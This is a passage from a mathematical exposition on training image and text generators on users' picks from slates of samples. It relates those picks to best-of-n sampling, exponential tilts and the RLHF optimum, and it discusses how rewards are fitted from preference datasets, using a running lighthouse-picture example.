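Writing $p_\infty$ for the limiting tilt, Verdun and colleagues use the inequality to show that

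$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\infty \,\|\, p_K) \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p[w]}{\mathbb{E}_p[w]^2}\right).$$

The error therefore falls at least as fast as $1/K$, and it is smaller when the weights vary less. For the lighthouses, the variance ratio is 0.328, so the bound at $K=4$ is 0.079 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.015 nats.

With finitely many outputs, the divergence shrinks as $1/K^2$, faster than the $1/K$ rate that Verdun and colleagues also claim is the best possible. Their own example has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. Their formula gives a divergence of about 0.053 nats at $K=4$, but direct calculation gives 0.111, 0.030 and 0.0066 nats for slates of one, two and four, so going from two to four cuts the divergence by a factor of more than four. Their derivation drops a variance term of order $1/K$. Each picked probability is off by an amount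 of order $1/K$, and KL divergence grows with the square of small errors, which gives the $1/K^2$ rate. The mistake doesn't affect their upper bound.

High sharpness still requires many candidates. For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee becomes $\sinh^2(\tau/2)/K$, where $\sinh$ is the hyperbolic sine. Bringing it down to 0.01 nats takes 28 candidates at $\tau = 1$ and 3,661 at $\tau = 5$. A sharp target puts nearly all its probability on the best output, which the user can pick only if it is in the slate.

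Let $M$ be the highest weight divided by the mean weight, minus one, and suppose no reward is negative. Verdun and colleagues prove that the average reward of the picks falls short of the tilt's by a fraction of at most $M/(M+K)$. For lighthouses in slates of four, $M$ is 1.5, so the shortfall is at most 27 per cent. The actual shortfall is 15 per cent.

### Always keeping the best

For best-of-$K$, the case of unlimited sharpness, the picked distribution has an exact formula. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a fresh draw has a reward no higher than $x$'s, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower. Output $x$ is the best of the slate if all $K$ candidates have rewards no higher than $r(x)$ and they are not all strictly lower. If no two different outputs share a reward,

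$$p^{\text{best}}_K(x) = F(x)^K - F^-(x)^K.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula. The formula also applies to types of output. In the lighthouse example, the best of four samples is a dusk view with probability $0.9^4 - 0.6^4 = 0.527$.

Many earlier papers stated that the KL divergence of best-of-$K$ from the base distribution is exactly $\ln K - (K-1)/K$ nats. The derivation replaces each output with its percentile $u$ in the ranking by reward. If rewards vary continuously, the percentile of a fresh draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of $K$ percentiles has density $K u^{K-1}$. The divergence is then the average of $\ln K + (K-1)\ln u$ over that density, which gives the stated expression because $\ln u$ averages $-1/K$.

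Beirami and colleagues show that for a model with finitely many outputs the formula is only an upper bound. In their example, a model produces two outputs with equal probability. Best-of-$K$ can at most eliminate the worse one, so the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats at $K=10$ and keeps growing with $K$.

The formula is nearly exact when duplicates are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most $2K(K-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most common output. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the gap for $K = 4$ is at most 0.000024 nats. Once the slate is big enough to contain the best output nearly every time, the true divergence stops growing, and the gap widens without limit as $K$ increases.

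When many outputs share a reward, $\delta$ in this test has to be the probability of the most common reward level. In the running example, users care only about the type of lighthouse picture, and one draw in ten is a storm. Best-of-4 then has a divergence of 0.522 nats, compared with the formula's 0.636, however rare each individual picture is.

The bound also applies to users who do not always keep the best output. Under any rule, a user can pick an output from a given set only if the slate contains one, so the pick comes from a set with base probability $u$ with probability at most $1-(1-u)^K$. When rewards vary continuously, best-of-$K$ reaches this maximum for the top fraction $u$ of the ranking at every $u$, so no rule can concentrate the picks more. Picking from four independent candidates can therefore move the distribution by at most 0.636 nats, whatever the user's taste.

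The picked output's win rate against a fresh draw has a similar ceiling. If the software draws $K$ candidates and then one more, each of the $K+1$ is equally likely to be the best. The best of the first $K$ therefore beats the extra draw with probability $K/(K+1)$, or 80 per cent for $K=4$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is the maximum win rate when the model has finitely many outputs. In the lighthouse example, the win rate is 76 per cent, counting ties as half a win.

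Best-of-$K$ uses only the ranking of the candidates, so it can increase divergence for very small gains in reward. Verdun and colleagues illustrate this with three outputs that have base probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 moves a lot of probability to the second output, although it is only slightly better than the first. The resulting average reward is 0.239, at a divergence of 0.425 nats. An exponential tilt with the same divergence moves probability mainly to the third output and reaches an average reward of 0.318. In their plot, best-of-$n$ needs about 50 samples to come close to the best available trade-off, whereas soft best-of-$n$ can stay near it for every $n$ if the sharpness is low enough.

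Best-of-$K$ and an exponential tilt give the same distribution in special cases. With continuous rewards, best-of-$K$ multiplies the base density by $K F(x)^{K-1}$, and a tilt multiplies it by a constant times $e^{\beta r(x)}$. These agree only if $F$ is an exponential function of reward, so the gap between an output's reward and the highest possible reward must follow an exponential distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that no other reward distribution gives an exact match.

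They also study long texts. If a text's reward is a sum of contributions from neighbouring tokens, and each token depends only on recent ones, then the divergence between best-of-$K$ and the tilt, divided by the text's length, tends to zero as texts get longer, provided $K$ grows exponentially with length. Verdun and colleagues explain why small slates raise the reward of long texts only slightly. When a text's reward is the average of $m$ independent parts, each between 0 and 1, the rewards of whole texts cluster around the mean, and the best of $K$ exceeds it by at most roughly $\sqrt{\ln K/(2m)}$. For 100 parts and 1,000 candidates, this bound is 0.19.

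### Large slates under other kinds of noise

The limit for Luce's rule depends on the tail of the Gumbel distribution. In a random utility model with a huge slate, the winning total $t$ is far above every reward, and a candidate with reward $r$ reaches it only if its noise exceeds $t - r$. For Gumbel noise, the chance of this is close to $e^{-(t-r)}$, so a candidate with a reward higher by $\Delta$ is $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely to reach $t$. Larger slates raise $t$ but leave this ratio unchanged, so the picked distribution converges. Any noise with an exponential tail, such as logistic noise, also leads to an exponential tilt.

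Gaussian noise has a thinner tail, proportional to $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$ apart from slowly varying factors. The same comparison gives a ratio of about $e^{\Delta t/\sigma^2}$, which grows with $t$. The highest of $K$ Gaussian noises is near $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, so the advantage of the better candidate is roughly

$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln K}}{\sigma}\right).$$

Under the probit model, users effectively choose more sharply as slates grow, without limit, so their picks concentrate on the samples with the highest reward. Given an unlimited slate of lighthouse samples, a probit user would pick only those with storms, while a Luce user would pick them a quarter of the time.

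However, the concentration is slow. With noise of the same variance as Gumbel noise, storms make up about 60 per cent of picks at a thousand candidates and about 80 per cent at a million. With two candidates, the shares of all three types stay within one percentage point of those under Luce's rule.

Noise with a heavier tail than the Gumbel has the opposite effect. Under Student's $t$ distribution, an extremely large error is only slightly more likely than one a little larger, so the ratio between the two candidates' chances of being picked tends to one. In a very large slate, the winner is then the candidate with the largest error, and the distribution of picks returns to the base distribution. If users occasionally misjudge a picture badly, showing them thousands of candidates could make their picks less informative than showing them a few.

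## Why picking amounts to RLHF, and where the match ends

RLHF trains a policy to maximize expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference model. The optimal policy is exactly the exponential tilt that describes picks from very large slates.

### The optimum in closed form

Fix a prompt and write $J(\pi)$ for the RLHF objective. Both of its terms are averages over outputs from $\pi$, so they combine into one sum:

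$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left[r(x) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right] = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

The last sum would be a KL divergence if the denominators inside the logarithm added up to one. Dividing them by their total makes them do so. Let

$$Z = \sum_x \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

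The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) both give this proof.

The argument requires $Z$ to be finite. With $\beta = 1$ and the base distribution as reference, $Z$ is the mean weight, so the large-slate limit of Ferbach and colleagues requires the same condition. If the mean weight is infinite, the objective has no maximum.

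Rearranging the last equation shows that a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimal policy's value by exactly $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) uses this identity to measure how well an algorithm learns to sample from a tilted distribution. For the lighthouses at $\beta = 1$, the highest possible value is $\ln 1.6$, or 0.470.

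| Distribution of lighthouses | Objective at $\beta = 1$ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.347 | 0.123 |
| Luce picks, $K = 2$ | 0.424 | 0.046 |
| Luce picks, $K = 4$ | 0.456 | 0.014 |
| Luce picks, $K \to \infty$ | 0.470 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.319 | 0.151 |

Best-of-4 has the highest mean reward of these distributions, but at $\beta = 1$ it does worse than the unchanged model because its divergence penalty of 0.522 exceeds its reward gain of 0.495. With a small enough $\beta$, it would do better.

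The optimum also solves the problem that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* starts from, which is to maximize expected reward under a fixed limit on divergence from the base. In the lighthouse example, Luce picks from unlimited slates have a mean reward of 0.607 and a divergence of 0.137 nats. No distribution within 0.137 nats of the base can have a higher mean reward, because its value of $J$ would then exceed the maximum.

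### Matching beta to sharpness and rounds

With the base distribution as reference and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives $p(x)\,w(x)/\mathbb{E}_p[w]$. The picked distribution approaches this as the slate grows, so a model that exactly reproduces the large-slate picks is an RLHF optimum. In the lighthouse example, the shares are again 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

If users choose with sharpness $\tau$, their weights are $e^{\tau r}$ and the same comparison gives $\beta = 1/\tau$. Since $\tau$ is the inverse of the size of the noise in users' judgements, $\beta$ equals the size of that noise. An RLHF developer sets $\beta$ directly, but for a model trained on picks it depends on how consistently users choose. If larger thumbnails halve the noise, $\beta$ halves too, without any change to the training code.

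Further rounds multiply the tilts. Suppose the developer trains a model on the picks, lets users pick from the new model's slates, and trains again. After $t$ rounds with very large slates, the distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{t\tau r(x)}$, and therefore

$$\beta = \frac{1}{t\tau}.$$

Ferbach and colleagues state this result for $\tau = 1$. In the lighthouse example, the second round starts from shares of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Multiplying by the weights 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.375, 0.75 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 2.125, gives 0.176, 0.353 and 0.471. The closed form at $\beta = 1/2$ gives the same shares in one step. Multiplying the base shares by the squared weights gives 0.6, 1.2 and 1.6, which are then divided by their sum, 3.4. A single round with sharpness 2 would also give these shares.

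Each of these rounds is an RLHF problem with $\beta = 1$ relative to the model just before it. Relative to the original model, $\beta$ falls to $1/2$ after two rounds, $1/3$ after three, and so on. A developer who wants a gentler change than one round produces can't get it by adjusting the number of rounds. Mixing unpicked samples into the training data softens the change, but the result is a weighted average of two distributions, which is generally not a tilt.

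### Every pick solves a small RLHF problem

Training on picks only maximises likelihood, so the reward must affect the earlier step, when the user chooses. In what Zeng and colleagues call perturbed utility, a person chooses probabilities that maximise expected reward minus a penalty. When the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a default policy, the RLHF formula gives these probabilities.

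For one slate, take the default to be a random pick, which gives each candidate probability $1/K$. The user's problem is then

$$\max_P\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k\, r(x_k) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \text{uniform}),$$

which is the problem with an entropy bonus that led to Luce's rule earlier, because the divergence from a random pick is $\ln K$ minus the entropy. So a Luce user with sharpness $1/\beta$ carries out RLHF on the slate, with an equal mix of its candidates as the reference model. In the slate with one daytime view, two dusk views and a storm, the picks have mean reward 0.924 and lie 0.113 nats from random choice, so the objective is 0.811.

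A slate is a sample from the base distribution. As the slate grows, its mix of candidates approaches that distribution, so the problem of choosing from the slate approaches the problem of choosing from everything the model can produce.

This also explains how picking avoids a calculation that makes the closed form hard to use. Zeng and colleagues note that computing the optimal probabilities exactly requires knowing all the options, and a language model has far too many possible responses to list. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation. Under Luce's rule, the total weight of the slate divided by $K$ serves as an estimate of $Z$. Nobody has to compute this estimate, although it is poor when $K$ is small.

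### What a small slate optimises

For finite $K$, the picked distribution is the base distribution times the reweighting factor $H_K(x)$. Since $H_K = e^{\ln H_K}$, this is the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ for the reward $\ln H_K(x)$. Any reweighting of the base distribution is optimal for some reward in this sense, so we learn little from the existence of such a reward, but its shape shows what picking from small slates does to users' preferences.

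In the lighthouse example, dusk is 0.693 better than day, and storm is 0.693 better than dusk. The replacement rewards have different steps.

| | From day to dusk | From dusk to storm |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reward | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| $\ln H_2$ | 0.329 | 0.224 |
| $\ln H_4$ | 0.516 | 0.416 |
| Best-of-4 | 2.095 | 0.673 |

When users pick from a small slate according to Luce's rule, the outputs keep their order but the relative differences between them shrink, more so among the outputs with higher weights. This happens because an output's own weight appears in the denominator of its pick probability. If an output already wins most of its slates, doubling its weight can't double its chance of winning.

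The size of the effect has a simple formula. If the reward of one picture rises slightly while its rivals stay the same, $\ln H_K$ rises by that amount times

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]},$$

where $q$ is the picture's pick probability in a random slate that contains it. The fraction is the average of $q$ over the slates in which users picked it. In slates of four, a daytime view passes on 80 per cent of a small improvement and a storm only 52 per cent. However good a picture becomes, $\ln H_K$ stays below $\ln K$.

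The replacement reward also depends on the base model, whereas an ordinary reward function would give a picture the same score whichever model had drawn it. Suppose users' tastes stay the same but the model draws storms 60 per cent of the time and daytime views 10 per cent. The two steps for $K = 4$ become 0.592 and 0.520, closer to the true 0.693, because each candidate has a smaller share of the total weight when the other samples are stronger.

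Best-of-4 distorts the rewards differently. Its replacement reward depends only on how often the model produces something worse, and users prefer a dusk view to the daytime views that make up 60 per cent of the model's output. The reward step from day to dusk therefore triples, while the step to storm stays about right. Multiplying all the users' rewards by ten would change neither step in the replacement reward.

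### Objectives based on win rates

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define a family of objectives that start from pairwise preferences instead of rewards. With opponents $y$ drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu$, a policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi,\; y\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(\Pr(x \text{ beats } y)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

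where $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. RLHF corresponds to the logit, $\Psi(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logit of a win probability is the difference in reward, $r(x) - r(y)$. Averaging over opponents leaves $r(x)$ minus a constant, and a constant doesn't affect the optimum. If $\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged, the policy maximises its average win rate against $\mu$.

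Picking from a slate of two also depends on win rates. It multiplies each sample's base probability by twice that sample's chance of beating a fresh draw, so the replacement reward is the logarithm of that chance plus $\ln 2$. The family's objective with $\Psi = \ln$ and base-model opponents is close to this, but it takes the logarithm of the chance of beating each opponent and then averages, whereas picking averages first. The order makes little difference for the lighthouses at $\beta = 1$. The logarithmic objective gives shares of 0.499, 0.352 and 0.149, and picking gives 0.504, 0.350 and 0.146. The plain win-rate objective changes the model less, giving 0.551, 0.324 and 0.125.

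Without the KL penalty, these differences would disappear. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that, under Bradley–Terry, all strictly increasing functions of the win probability then lead to the same best policy. In the lighthouse example, that policy draws only storms. With the penalty, the choice of function determines how much divergence a given improvement justifies.

This choice matters when preferences are nearly certain. If users always preferred dusk to day, the logit would be infinite, and the RLHF optimum would contain no daytime views at any value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic, and they recommend a bounded $\Psi$ for this reason. Small slates also limit the effect. Thirteen per cent of the model's slates of four contain only daytime views, so at least that share of picks would be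 daytime views, whatever users preferred.

### Reading a reward from two models

The closed form also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when users compare two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, therefore treats $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. For the lighthouses the constant is $\ln 1.6$, and subtracting it changes rewards of 0, 0.693 and 1.386 to −0.470, 0.223 and 0.916.

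The same calculation on a model trained on picks gives $\ln H_K$, which is the users' reward only when slates are very large. Suppose an analyst compares the original lighthouse model with one that perfectly reproduces the picks from slates of four. At $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 0.932 higher for storms than for daytime views. The analyst would predict that users prefer the storm in 72 per cent of direct comparisons, when the true figure is 80 per cent. An analyst who knew $K$ and had samples from the original model could correct the error by searching for rewards that produce the observed $\ln H_K$.

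### When the match is exact

The distribution of users' picks equals the RLHF optimum only when slates are very large and users follow Luce's rule. With few candidates, the match is approximate. For four candidates and rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 nats only if $\beta$ is at least about 2.5. For probit users, the matching $\beta$ never settles at a fixed value, however large the slate.

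All users must also share one reward function. If half of them follow one reward and half another, the distribution of their picks is the average of two tilted distributions, which generally differs from the distribution tilted by the average reward.

The match requires the trained model to reproduce the distribution of picks exactly, which takes unlimited capacity and data. When it can't, the two methods lead to different approximations. Maximum likelihood minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{picks}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which heavily penalises the model for missing outputs that users picked. RLHF minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{optimum})$, which penalises the model for producing outputs that are rare under the optimum.

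If a network can draw only two of the three types of lighthouse, the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ is to draw day and dusk equally often and never draw storms, the type users like best. The objective is then 0.288 lower than it would be if the network could draw all three. Maximum likelihood has no acceptable solution here, because giving zero probability to any type in the data makes the loss infinite.

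Finally, the comparison has to be made within each prompt. Suppose half of all requests are for lighthouses and half for butterflies, and every lighthouse has a reward one unit higher than every butterfly. Each slate produces one pick, so half the picks are still lighthouses. If a developer ignored the prompts and applied RLHF at $\beta = 1$ to the pooled pictures, lighthouses would rise to 73 per cent. Ordinary RLHF avoids this because it generates a response to each prompt and leaves the mix of prompts unchanged.

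### Differences in practice

Training on users' picks doesn't require a reward model, rejected outputs or probabilities. The standard RLHF algorithm calculates the probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model, but many image generators can't calculate the probability of the pictures they produce. Training on picks also involves no learned score whose errors the model could exploit, though users can make mistakes.

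Even if two training methods have the same optimum, the trained networks may behave differently on new prompts. Lambert reports that RLHF generalises far better across domains than training on example answers. He attributes this partly to feedback on whole responses, including ones the model should avoid. The gap could be a different size for picks because, unlike most example answers, they come from the model itself. But training on picks uses the same kind of loss as training on example answers, and it also lacks negative examples.

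Picking and RLHF also differ on rare outputs. Neither can find an output that the base model never produces. But if an output has probability one in a million, RLHF with a small enough $\beta$ can prescribe a very large increase in that probability, while one round of picks from slates of four can at most quadruple it.

Long outputs make this limit severe. Suppose users judge albums of 100 independently drawn lighthouses, and an album's reward is the sum of its pictures' rewards. The RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ tilts each picture separately, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows for additive rewards. The share of pictures with storms rises to 25 per cent, and the pictures' divergences add up to about 13.7 nats. Picking one album from $K$ can't move the distribution by more than $\ln K - (K-1)/K$ nats, so users would need slates of more than two million albums to match that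 total. Reinforcement learning can reach the optimum with far fewer samples at a time, because it changes the policy in small steps and draws new samples after each one. Real text doesn't consist of independent parts with separate rewards, so these figures are only illustrative.

### Paying for information

Economists arrived at the same formula by studying people who have to decide how much attention to give a choice. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider someone choosing among $N$ actions with unknown payoffs $v_1, \dots, v_N$. The person starts with beliefs about the payoffs and can learn more, in any way they like, before choosing. The model subtracts $\lambda$ from their expected payoff for each nat by which they expect to reduce their uncertainty. This penalty is natural if people learn by asking yes-or-no questions and each question carries a fixed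 penalty, because the expected number of questions is proportional to the reduction in entropy.

Let $P^0_i$ be the probability of choosing action $i$ averaged over all possible payoffs, and $P_i(v)$ the probability when the payoffs are $v$. At the optimum, the cost of information equals $\lambda$ times the average KL divergence of $P(v)$ from $P^0$. The person therefore maximises the average of

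$$\sum_i P_i(v)\,v_i - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(v)\,\|\,P^0\big),$$

which is the RLHF objective with $\lambda$ as $\beta$ and $P^0$ as the reference model. The solution is

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P^0_i\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P^0_j\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}.$$

In RLHF the developer takes the reference model as given, whereas here the person also chooses $P^0$. The best choice maximizes the average of $\lambda \ln \sum_j P^0_j e^{v_j/\lambda}$, which is the term $\beta \ln Z$ in the RLHF derivation.

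In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a commuter can take a train or one of two buses. The train's payoff is known to be 1/2. One bus is fast, with payoff 1, and the other is slow, with payoff 0, but the commuter doesn't know which is which. Since one of the buses always beats the train, the commuter uses all their attention to tell the buses apart and gives the train a $P^0$ of zero. The formula then never assigns the train any probability, just as RLHF can't restore an output that has zero probability under the reference model.

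When the actions look alike in advance, $P^0_i = 1/N$ and the formula reduces to Luce's rule, whatever the person believes about the general level of payoffs. Independent samples look alike in this sense until the user examines them. If users allocate attention as the formula assumes, their sharpness is $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how much effort attention takes. A model trained on their picks from very large slates is then an RLHF optimum with $\beta = \lambda$. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$. Someone choosing a book cover would study the four pictures more carefully than someone passing the time, and their picks would move the model further.

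The argument is weaker for real thumbnails, because a user can tell a storm from a daytime view at a glance, so the starting probabilities need not be equal. Matějka and McKay also show that a rationally inattentive person ignores an option they know to be a duplicate, and that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which no random utility model allows.

Deriving Luce's rule from rational inattention also depends on the assumed information cost function. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for given prior beliefs, other cost functions can produce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive noise. Rational inattention alone therefore can't explain why users would follow Luce's rule rather than, say, a probit model.

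## Learning a reward or a policy from recorded picks

The lighthouse calculations started from known rewards, but a developer must infer them from a log of what users did. If the log stores every slate along with its pick, the developer can estimate the rewards assuming Luce's rule, up to an additive constant for each prompt and in units of the noise. If the log stores only the enlarged images, the estimated rewards are distorted.

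### What the logs contain

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, built a dataset that fits the choice model closely. They downloaded the history of a Discord channel where a bot ran Stable Diffusion. A user sent a prompt, the bot returned several images, and the user sent a favourite back for refinement. The messages followed a fixed format, so pattern matching recovered both the slate and the pick. The dataset has 25,205 slates containing 98,807 images, and 94 per cent of the slates have four images. Images in the same slate differ only in their random seed, as independent draws from one distribution should. Users could not record a tie, and those who liked none of the images left no record.

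*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) built a web application that shows two images and lets the user choose one or declare a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, two images with ties gave better user engagement and agreement between raters than either two or four images without ties. The experiments used 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. The second version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). The images come from several models with varying settings, so a pair is often not two draws from one base distribution. The data identify users by anonymous codes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these codes to fit separate rewards for 631 people, but most work pools all users.

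Other datasets rely on paid judges. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, 50 to label images and 7 to check quality. For each of 107,515 prompts, one labeller ranked four images from different sources. Each ranking gives six pairwise choices, and together these make up 645,090 of the dataset's 798,090 choices. The rest come from a test set in which ten people ranked each group of nine or ten images.

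*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) combines paid judgements with picks from ordinary use. Its 1.17 million comparisons include pairs made from 331,955 Midjourney images, where users had picked from slates of four. In the paid part, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and the training set includes only those pairs with more than 95 per cent agreement. This filter removes close calls, so the remaining choices look more consistent than a single person's would, and rewards fitted to these choices are likely to be too far apart.

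JourneyDB is larger than any of these, but it contains only the upscaled images. Sun and colleagues also removed Midjourney's settings from the prompts, including the version number, so the cleaned prompt does not show which version of the model generated an image.

### The likelihood of a pick

Suppose the log contains a slate $x_1,\dots,x_K$ and the pick $x_k$. The probability of both is the probability that the model draws this slate times the probability that the user then picks $x_k$. Its logarithm is

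$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln p(x_j) \;+\; r(x_k) \;-\; \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}.$$

The first sum does not involve the reward, so it does not affect which reward function maximises the likelihood. A developer can therefore fit the rewards without knowing the base distribution, and can combine slates from several models, as in Pick-a-Pic. Once the slate is known, how often the model draws storms is not evidence of how much users like them.

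Differentiating the log-likelihood of the pick with respect to $r(x_j)$ gives $1 - P_j$ for the picked candidate and $-P_j$ for every other candidate, where $P_j$ is the predicted pick probability. In the lighthouse slate with one daytime view, two dusk views and a storm, a model that starts with equal rewards predicts 0.25 for each. If the user picks the storm, the gradient is 0.75 for its reward and $-0.25$ for each of the others, so training raises the storm's reward and lowers the rest. Training converges when the predicted picks match the observed picks on average.

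Larger slates give more information per pick, but only up to a limit. If preferences are weak and the reward is an unknown coefficient times one measurable feature, such as brightness, then the information a pick gives about the coefficient is proportional to the variance of the feature within the slate. For $K$ independent draws, this variance averages $(K-1)/K$ of the feature's variance under the base distribution. On average, a pick from four images therefore gives 1.5 times as much information as a pick from two, and a pick from an unlimited slate would give only twice as much.

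The likelihood can also account for screen position by adding a constant for each position to the reward of the image shown there. The model fills the positions at random, so an analyst can estimate these constants separately from the rewards. Leaving them out biases the estimated differences in reward towards zero. Suppose users pick the left image of two equally good ones two-thirds of the time. The storm would then beat the daytime view 89 per cent of the time when shown on the left and 67 per cent when shown on the right. An analyst who ignored position would see only the average, 78 per cent, and estimate a difference in reward of 1.25 instead of 1.39.

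The effect of position is harder to separate from reward in Pick-a-Pic, because the winning image stays on the screen while a new one replaces the loser. If users favour the left side, images on the left tend to stay on the screen, and their repeated wins look like high reward.

When the winner is kept for the next comparison, its chance of winning again also depends on whether the user judges it afresh each time. Suppose three images have equal reward and the first has beaten the second. If the noise is fresh for each comparison, the first image beats the third half the time. If the noise represents a lasting taste for each image, the first beats the third two times in three, because the user is already known to prefer it to one rival. With lasting Gumbel noise, the survivor of a run has the same distribution as a single pick from all the images in the run, so an analyst could treat a run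 of five images as one slate of five.

Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each image, which pulls the two rewards together even when users have a clear preference. If users declare a tie in 30 per cent of comparisons between a storm and a daytime view, and otherwise prefer the storm by four to one, the storm gets 71 per cent of the wins and the fitted difference in reward is 0.90. Treating a tie as a third option with its own probability would avoid this.

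### Splitting a pick into pairs

Reward-learning software usually takes pairs as input. A pick from $K$ candidates can supply $K-1$ pairs, each with the pick as the winner and a rejected candidate as the loser. Tang and Feng (2025) recount in *Beyond Pairwise* that InstructGPT's developers similarly turned rankings into all possible pairs.

Under Luce's rule, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these pairs gives the right rewards, given enough data. If a slate contains a storm and a daytime view, the split data include that pair only when the user picked one of the two. In those cases the odds are four to one, whatever else was on the screen. This argument fails if users violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

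All the pairs come from one decision, so they are not independent evidence. With $K$ equally good candidates, software that treats the pairs as separate decisions understates the variance of its estimates by a factor of $K/2$. With four candidates, its standard errors are too small by a factor of 1.4.

Splitting also makes the estimates slightly less precise. Suppose a developer knows the lighthouse rewards up to a common scale and estimates that scale from repeated picks from the slate of one daytime view, two dusk views and a storm. The split method needs 5 per cent more picks than the $K$-way likelihood for the same precision. It needs 12 per cent more with users of sharpness 2, and no extra picks with equal rewards.

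To save storage, a developer can keep only the pick and one rejected candidate chosen at random. The odds within the pair are still the ratio of their weights. Economists use the same property to study choices with too many options to analyse in full, such as where to live.

Choosing pairs by quality biases the fitted reward. For example, a common shortcut keeps only the best and worst candidates from a ranking. Suppose users rank a daytime view, a dusk view and a storm according to the Plackett–Luce model. The order storm, dusk, day has probability 8/21, and its reverse has probability 1/21. Among the pairs kept that contain the storm and the daytime view, the storm therefore wins by eight to one instead of four to one. The fitted difference in reward is 2.08, which is 50% larger than the true difference of 1.39.

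Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, prove an error bound for the pairwise likelihood when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Let $a_s$ and $b_s$ be the features of the two candidates in comparison $s$, and let

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} (a_s - b_s)(a_s - b_s)^{\top},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the estimate. They measure the error in the feature weights in units set by $V$, and their bound on it grows only like $\sqrt{d \ln t}$ after $t$ comparisons. $V$ grows in proportion to $t$ in every direction in which the pairs differ, so the error itself falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ there. In directions where the pairs never differ, more data do not help.

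Scheid and colleagues choose pairs for their variety because the reward model learns less from two excellent answers that are nearly the same than from an excellent answer and a very different one. However, their theorem assumes that each comparison has its own random outcome, so it doesn't cover pairs split from a single pick.

### How well fitted rewards predict new picks

If users choose at random according to Luce's rule, most of their picks can't be predicted reliably, even when the rewards are known exactly. In the lighthouse example, always guessing the candidate with the highest reward would identify 39 per cent of picks from slates of four, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Low accuracy in predicting picks can therefore result from a poor reward model or from noisy users.

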